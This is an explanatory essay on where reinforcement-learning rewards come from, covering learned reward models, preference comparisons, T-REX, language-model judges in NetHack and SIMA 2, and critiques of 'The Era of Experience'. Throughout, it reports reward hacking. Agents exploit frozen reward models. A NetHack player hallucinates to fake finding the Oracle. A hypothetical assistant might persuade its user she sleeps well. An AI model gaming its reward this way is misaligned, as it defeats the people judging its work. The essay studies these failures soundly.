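In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, who helped design AlphaZero and MuZero, and three colleagues proposed that all the abilities we call intelligence can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. An agent pursuing even a simple reward in a rich environment needs perception, memory and the ability to deal with other agents, so it has a reason to develop them. As a small example, MuZero needs to keep track of captures in Go.

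The hypothesis is about what follows once an agent has a reward, and it leaves open where the reward comes from. In one of the paper's examples, a kitchen robot's reward might be how healthily its user eats, the user's positive feedback, or a measure of the user's endorphins. These rewards would probably produce three different robots, and only the first would reliably serve healthy food.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to the assumption that reward is a single number. They accept that a single number could produce some abilities, such as imitation, and that a game like Go may have one clear objective. But they argue that most decisions involve several conflicting objectives. Silver and colleagues had written that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that some good compromises are not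 optimal under any weighting.

For example, suppose that a delivery robot can choose between three routes, with invented scores for safety and speed:

| Route | Safety | Speed | Equal weights | 70% safety, 30% speed | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footpath | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Main road | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Side street | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The side street is the only route that is tolerable on both counts, but no weighted sum would pick it, because it gets 4 whatever the weights and one of the other routes always gets at least 5. A reward equal to the lower of the two scores is also a single number, and it would pick the side street, as the last column shows.

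No single number can rank all outcomes correctly if any gain in safety, however tiny, must outweigh every gain in speed, and both can vary continuously. The VP9 reward similarly puts the bitrate limit before quality, but it avoids this problem by only comparing an attempt with earlier ones.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent with separate rewards could adapt faster when priorities change, because it would already have learned about each objective, while an agent that had only seen the total would lack that knowledge. Their argument fits MuZero's sharp drop in success when Anand and colleagues gave it new robot-arm tasks. But separate rewards would give designers more work, since they would have to supply several numbers and a rule for trading them off.

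### Which goals can a reward express?

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when maximizing a total of single-number rewards can express a goal. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, where a history is everything an agent observes and does. The preferences also cover gambles, such as a 50% chance of one history and a 50% chance of another. A suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

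- **Completeness:** for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** if A is at least as good as B, it remains so when both are mixed with the same chance of some C.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal indifference:** adding the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor that depends only on that step.

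The first four conditions are standard in the theory of rational choice. On their own they guarantee a reward that may depend on the entire history. With the fifth, a reward that looks only at the latest step $t$ is enough, and the worth $u$ of a history that starts with $t$ and continues with $h$ is

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1, which can differ from step to step.

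Chess meets these conditions easily, but someone still had to choose how much a draw is worth. A reward of 0 for a draw makes a certain draw as good as an even chance of winning or losing. A player who needs to win in the last round to take the title would prefer the gamble, so a reward designed for that player would put a draw closer to a loss.

Other goals fail one of the conditions. Some people would say justice and mercy can't be ranked against each other, which would violate completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that anyone who writes a goal as a reward rules out such incomparable values, perhaps without noticing.

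Goals with a limit can violate independence. Suppose we want the highest average quality for a set of videos, as long as the average bitrate stays within a target. Setting A gives 38 decibels and exactly meets the target. Setting B gives 42 but is 10 units over, so A is better. Now suppose half of the videos use setting C, which gives 34 decibels and is 10 units under. A and C average 36 decibels, while B and C average 38 and meet the target, so B is now the better choice for the other half. Mandhane and colleagues stated the VP9 problem in this form, and they say that competing with past results solves a slightly different problem.

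The fifth condition fails when the correct action depends on what the agent did before. For example, the agent in the room with the button and the lamp might have to do two different things in a row, in either order. Flipping the switch is then correct if the agent has just pressed the button, but wrong if it has just flipped the switch. A reward that depends only on the latest action can't express this task, but one that also depends on the previous action can. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already proved that rewards of the simpler kind can't express some tasks, and gave an efficient method for identifying those tasks.

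The theorem also implies that the discount is part of the goal, which is why MuZero's discount could favor a slow run in Skiing.

Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that builds the reward and the discount from any preferences that meet the five conditions, but somebody has to supply those preferences. For chess, it is enough to know that a win beats a draw, that a draw beats a loss, and how a draw compares with a coin toss between a win and a loss. For the kitchen robot, somebody would have to compare a healthy dinner that the user leaves on the plate with a greasy one that the user enjoys, and then make similar comparisons for everything else that can happen in a kitchen.

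## Can the reward be learned, as the dynamics were?

MuZero could learn the dynamics of its games because it could correct its predictions against the results of play. It could learn to predict reward in the same way, but only because the environment returned a reward to compare with its predictions. A program that has to learn what is good without a score needs some other way to correct its predictions.

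Suppose a kitchen robot predicts that a glass will survive a firm grip. If the glass breaks, the robot can learn that it was wrong even with nobody else in the room. Now suppose the robot judges that serving dinner ten minutes early is worth breaking a glass. It breaks the glass and serves dinner early, exactly as it predicted. Only somebody who cares about the glass can tell the robot that it judged wrongly, and that correction is also a judgment.

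According to the asymmetry argument, a system can correct a wrong prediction by observing what happens next, but only another judgment can correct a wrong judgment of what is good. If the argument is right, no amount of experience could replace the reward MuZero is given, even though experience was enough for it to learn the dynamics.

### Are people's reactions observations too?

One reply is that the owner of the glass is part of the robot's environment. The robot can observe her frowning, complaining or switching it off, and learn to predict these reactions. Microsoft's *Inferring rewards through interaction* describes a related approach, interaction-grounded learning, in which an agent never receives a reward and has to infer one from users' responses. A version for recommender systems allows the same response to mean different things in different contexts. One attraction is that nobody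 has to write a reward by hand.

But a reaction has to be interpreted before it can serve as a reward. Suppose a user clicks on eight of every ten celebrity stories that a news site offers. One hypothesis, $H_1$, is that the user enjoys these stories and that people click on what they enjoy. Another, $H_2$, is that the user regrets reading them and that people click on what they will regret. If both hypotheses predict eight clicks in ten, Bayes' rule gives

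$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid \text{clicks})}{P(H_2 \mid \text{clicks})} = \frac{P(\text{clicks} \mid H_1)}{P(\text{clicks} \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} = 1 \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

so a million more clicks would leave the odds where they started. The two hypotheses recommend opposite policies, and the site can choose between them only with an assumption about what a click expresses. It could ask the user the next morning. That would probably help, but it means treating the morning's answer as more authoritative than the click.

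A better reply appeals to later consequences, because most judgments of what is good rest partly on predictions. Someone who approves a recipe and then hates the soup learns that their approval was mistaken. Experience corrects many bad judgments this way, and a program that observed enough dinners could learn to predict the corrections.

So the asymmetry argument seems right, but it proves less than it first appears to. A program can learn a reward once somebody has decided which observations get the last word on what is good. Learning the dynamics requires no such decision. When EfficientZero compared an imagined state with the real one that followed, nobody's opinion came into it. (People do choose what a model should predict, and MuZero's designers left out the screen. That choice affects how much the model learns, but not whether a given prediction comes true.)

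Researchers have tried giving the last word to paid raters, to rankings of recorded games and to language models.

### Learning Atari from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs on seven Atari games without giving them the score. They also hid lost lives and the ends of games, for the same reason Burda and colleagues later hid the ends of games from their curious agents. While a program played, a contractor watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which clip was better. The contractor could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them.

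A neural network called a reward model learned from these answers to give every moment of play a number. If the numbers in the two clips add up to $R_1$ and $R_2$, the model's predicted probability that the contractor prefers the first clip is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

With totals of 2 and 1, for example, the predicted chance that the contractor picks the first clip is 73%. If the contractor then picks the second, training lowers the first total and raises the second. The formula has the same form as the Elo formula for chess players, and a difference of 1 in total reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. Meanwhile, the game-playing program trained on the model's numbers as if they were the score, using an ordinary learning method without planning.

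Contractors made 5,500 comparisons per game, each taking three to five seconds, and saw less than 1% of the play. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 they spent on computing.

The programs learned a fair amount in most of the games, though usually less than programs trained on the score. In the racing game Enduro, the contractors' program did better than one trained on the score with the same kind of method. A beginner in Enduro seldom passes another car by accident and so seldom earns points, but the contractors tended to prefer clips in which the car was making progress toward passing. In Q\*bert, the program never got beyond the first level, perhaps because a second or two of Q\*bert is hard to judge. (Each result with human raters comes from a single run.)

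Comparisons are most useful when no score exists for the desired behavior. A simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour. Another program learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive alongside the other cars in Enduro instead of passing them. The game's dynamics were the same, but its own score could not have taught this behavior.

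For the seven ordinary games, the researchers gave the contractors one or two sentences of instructions on how to judge play, then measured success by the hidden score. For the backflips and the new way of driving, the researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the results by watching.

### Exploiting the learned reward

The contractors compared clips throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to win any, and its rallies repeated the same sequence of shots endlessly. The comparisons in this experiment were generated from the true score rather than by contractors, so human error wasn't the cause. The reward model had been trained only on clips of early play and had learned just part of what the score rewards.

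In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained programs on nine Atari games, starting from recordings of an expert player and continuing with up to 6,800 comparisons. The recordings helped greatly in games where rewards are rare. A program that had both recordings and comparisons averaged about 3,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge and about 52,000 in Private Eye, while programs with comparisons alone made no progress in either game. MuZero, which received every point as it was scored but had no recordings, averaged 0 and 15,300. The expert in the recordings did better than all of them, averaging 33,220 and 72,415. Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman play in only two games, Pong and Enduro.

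In most of these runs, the rater was again a program that used the game's score. The score therefore still determined which clip counted as better, but the player learned about it only through a few thousand comparisons between pairs of clips. These comparisons didn't show how much better one clip was. If one clip earned no points, the result was the same whether the other earned 10 points or 100.

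When people did the rating, the results were similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The raters made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, and they also had their own ideas about good play. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the program sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked the program down for dying, although dying does not lower the score, and the program became passive. Judged against the score, these ratings looked like errors. Without the score, the only way to separate the raters' mistakes from their preferences would have been to ask them.

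Ibarz and colleagues then took the finished reward models from successful runs, froze them, and used them to train new programs from scratch. The frozen models were not significantly better for training than models that were still learning in any game, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye the new programs did much worse. Their predicted reward rose steeply while their true score collapsed, because they had found behavior for which the model predicted too much reward.

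A simple calculation shows why training finds such behavior. Suppose that a program can choose among 100 kinds of behavior, that their true worth follows a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model's errors independently follow the same curve. The highest predicted reward will then average about 3.5, but the true worth of that behavior will average only about 1.8. With 10,000 kinds of behavior, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7, so the reward model overestimates the chosen behavior by more when the search is wider. The true worth still rises in this calculation. It would fall, as it did in Hero, only if the errors were larger for unusual behavior, as one would expect from a network trained only on ordinary play.

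MuZero's search also exploits errors in its model of the dynamics, but when MuZero overrates a move and plays it, the game shows what the move was worth. A frozen reward model gets no such feedback. While raters are still comparing clips, however, they soon see the exploit and can mark it down. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the comparisons had stopped.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

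T-REX, a method introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019), learns from recordings of bad play as long as somebody has ranked them. It challenges the common assumption that a program that learns from recordings can't do much better than the players in them.

Earlier methods looked for a reward that would make the demonstrator's play look nearly optimal. That is the wrong reward if the demonstrator plays badly, and it is too easy to find, since any play is optimal if every reward is zero. T-REX instead looks for a reward that gives higher totals to higher-ranked recordings. A reward of zero everywhere can't do that, because it gives every recording the same total. If the better games have more broken bricks, for example, the learned reward can keep rising for games with more broken bricks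 than any recording contains.

For each of eight Atari titles, Brown and colleagues used 12 recorded games that a program had played at different stages of its training. They blacked out the score and the number of lives, then trained the reward on pairs of excerpts, using the same kind of formula as for the clips. Finally, they trained a new player on that reward for 50 million frames.

| Game | Best recorded game | T-REX |
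|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best recording in seven of the eight games, although each figure is the best of three training runs. The method seems to have worked as intended in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, where the learned reward tracked the true score well beyond the range of the recordings.

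The most striking result came in Q\*bert, where the player scored 32,346 points even though the learned reward matched the score poorly. The player earned them by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the recordings showed. The trick was much like one that Chrabaszcz and colleagues had found a year earlier. In Pong, the learned reward favored long games without a clear winner, and in Hero the player scored nothing.

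The ranking came from the true score, so the score again determined which play counted as better. Brown and colleagues also paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to say which of two recordings was better. Their choices matched the score only 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the game, but T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

In a further test with simulated robots, nobody ranked the recordings. T-REX instead treated recordings from later in the demonstrator's training as better, and on most of the tasks it learned about as well as from the true ranking. The order of the recordings still reflected the true reward, because the demonstrator had improved over time by training on that reward.

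### A language model as the judge

Language models have learned from a great many human judgments, so they may be able to supply the ones a program needs. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) tested this on NetHack, an old and very difficult computer game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon. On 10% to 20% of its screens, NetHack displays a short message, such as "The door opens." The researchers showed pairs of these messages to Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and asked which was the better sign. They then trained a reward model on the answers, as others had done with human raters.

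The player's reward for a message $m$ was

$$r(m) = \begin{cases} \hat r(m) / N(m)^{\beta} & \text{if } \hat r(m) \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward model's output, and $N$ is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. With $\beta = 1$, opening a second door would give half as much reward as opening the first, so the player would gain little by repeatedly opening and closing one door. The threshold $\epsilon$ removes weak preferences, which are mostly noise.

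A player trained only on this reward scored higher than one trained on the game score. According to Klissarov and colleagues, no program trained by deep reinforcement learning on an internal reward alone had done this before in a complex game where points are fairly frequent. A player trained on both did better still.

Going down a level and collecting gold both earn points, so the player trained on the score hurried down the dungeon, where the monsters are stronger, before it was ready for them. The player trained on Llama 2's preferences killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Llama 2 also rewarded events such as opening a door, which earns no points in NetHack but often leads to something that does, so its preferences worked partly as estimates of value. MuZero had to learn its values from millions of results, while Llama 2 could draw on what people had written.

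This is probably the best evidence that a learned reward can replace a game's own without making the program play worse. But the game's score still played a part. The messages came from games played by an earlier program that had trained on the score for up to a billion steps. The researchers' prompt to Llama 2 also contained hints about maximizing the score, killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. Without the hints the player still did well, but not as well. The researchers also used the score to measure their success.

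When the two rewards were combined on a harder task, the player learned to get credit for finding a character it had not reached. The environment gave a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, who lives more than five levels down. The player trained on both rewards succeeded about 30% of the time, which no earlier program had approached without human demonstrations, but the researchers saw that it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters. If the player then stood near a monster without attacking, the monster would eventually look like the Oracle, and the environment would record a success.

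The player trained on the environment's reward alone did not discover this trick, probably because it never survived long enough. Klissarov and colleagues use the term "misalignment by composition" for this effect, in which rewards that each produce acceptable behavior on their own can produce unwanted behavior when combined. They also report that when hallucinated Oracles didn't count, Llama 2's player could still find the real one, though less often.

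### Models that set the task and mark it

NetHack has a score, but many open-ended games do not, and neither do tasks in a kitchen. *SIMA 2* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, observes that until recently reinforcement learning research had largely sidestepped the questions of what goal to pursue and how to measure progress toward it. The program SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini, Google's language model, that plays three-dimensional video games as a person would, by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. It learned from recordings of human play and then from tasks that a computer could check.

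The researchers tested whether SIMA 2 could keep improving without human help in ASKA, a Viking village-building game it had not been trained on. Another Gemini model suggested tasks that looked achievable from the current situation. A third scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The score depended on whether SIMA 2 had followed the instruction and whether it had done anything unnecessary. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts.

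One experiment used a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out the campfire. SIMA 2's scores rose with each round of training until they passed 50 across the whole list. They approached the scores that Gemini gave to human players, and on some tasks exceeded them.

These marks are hard to interpret because Gemini's marks were used both to train SIMA 2 and to measure its progress. In the Atari experiments, researchers could check the hidden game score to see when a program was exploiting its reward model. A rising mark from Gemini can mean that SIMA 2 got better at gathering berries or that it got better at looking good on video. The main safeguard is that the researchers adjusted the marking scheme until its marks agreed with people's preferences in a small set of recordings. People's judgments therefore still set the standard, but they were used before this training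 began. Christiano and colleagues also collected the comparisons that led to endless rallies in Pong before training began.

*SIMA 2* also reports self-improvement in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3. There, one neural network predicts what happens next, another sets the task and another decides whether the player has succeeded, so even the dynamics are learned. Anyone can spot an error in the dynamics, such as a player walking through a wall, by comparing it with real footage, but if Gemini gives a careless attempt full marks, catching the error requires someone else's judgment.

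Developers can go further and reward a language model for agreeing with itself. The model answers the same mathematics question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a point. Simple arithmetic shows both the promise and the danger of this rule. Suppose that there are ten questions. On six of them, the right answer is the most common one and comes up in 50% of attempts. On the other four, the right answer comes up in 30% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 45%. The model starts with an accuracy of

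$$\frac{6 \times 50\% + 4 \times 30\%}{10} = 42\%$$

Training pushes the most common answer to each question toward 100%, so accuracy rises to 60% without an answer key. But the model now never gives the right answer to the four questions where its most common answer was wrong. More voting can't reveal this, because the model gives the same answer every time on all ten questions.

A model rewarded for agreement could also score perfectly by answering "7" to every question, even though most of its answers would be wrong. Rewarding a model for confidence in its answers has the same weakness, because it can be confident and wrong. In mathematics, a teacher with the answer key can discover the problem. Rewarding agreement would be more worrying for questions without an answer key, where a learned reward would be most useful.

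### Rewards from experience

In their 2025 essay "The Era of Experience", Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and David Silver propose that rewards come from what an agent observes in its environment, rather than from people who judge an action before they know its consequences. They expect future agents to learn over long lifetimes of acting in the world, instead of mainly from human data.

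The proposal avoids one weakness of raters, who can only reward what they recognize as good. A Go expert rating AlphaGo's moves one at a time might have given low scores to some of the best. But an environment contains many things that could be measured, and an agent needs to know which of them to increase.

Silver and Sutton's answer has two levels, which *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a critical blog post, describes as a high-level objective that represents what people want and a lower-level reward function that selects and combines measured signals. A little human guidance at the upper level could then direct a lot of independent learning at the lower one.

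Suppose someone asks an assistant to help her sleep better, and the assistant starts by maximizing the hours of sleep her wristband records. It might discover that the wristband counts lying still as sleep, and persuade her to spend ten hours in bed. She complains that she is exhausted. The reward function then changes to give less weight to the wristband and more to how alert she is at work, and the assistant tries again.

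In the sleep example, her complaint changed the reward because somebody had already decided that complaints take priority over wristband readings. The proposal leaves open the blog post's questions about which observations should become rewards, how their meaning should change with context, and which should take priority when two conflict. According to the post, Silver and Sutton don't explain how the process would work, or how an agent with an adaptable reward function would avoid drifting away from what the user meant.

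Ibarz and colleagues' results offer Silver and Sutton some support. Raters who kept comparing clips caught exploits early, and they needed to see very little of the play. A user who keeps complaining might correct an assistant in much the same way. But an Atari program can only show its raters clips, whereas an assistant talks to its user all day and can influence her judgment. It could improve her sleep or convince her that she is sleeping well, and if the reward depends only on her satisfaction, it would earn the reward either way. A Go player can't earn a win like this, because it can't change how the game is scored.

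*“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* is a reply by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. He agrees with Silver and Sutton about where AI is going, and expects powerful future systems to be reinforcement learning agents that are in many ways more like MuZero than like language models. But he strongly disagrees that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make such agents follow human commands or care about human welfare. He had made the same complaint about an earlier proposal by the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

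In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects the next generation of AI to bring back failures in which a system follows the letter of its instructions but not their intent. Language models usually grasp what people mean by a request, but he argues that this advantage will not last, because the reward functions of reinforcement learning agents are written in code, not natural language. He also discusses goal misgeneralization, in which a program learns the wrong goal even though its reward was right during training, so a better reward would not necessarily prevent it.

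His point about code holds for MuZero and for every Atari game. It holds less well for SIMA 2, where Gemini marks each attempt according to written instructions, or for the NetHack player. Adding one sentence to Llama 2's prompt, asking it to prefer players that maximize their gold, produced a player that collected 106% more gold than one trained without any hints. A sentence favoring combat produced 150% more kills, and someone who can't program could have written either sentence.

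But rewards in natural language are not reliably safer. Klissarov and colleagues reworded their prompt for the Oracle task without really changing its meaning, then retrained the player. It had originally learned to eat the yellow mold and hallucinate, but after the rewording it learned to go down the dungeon and look for the Oracle. The researchers would have had trouble guessing in advance which prompt would produce the player they wanted.
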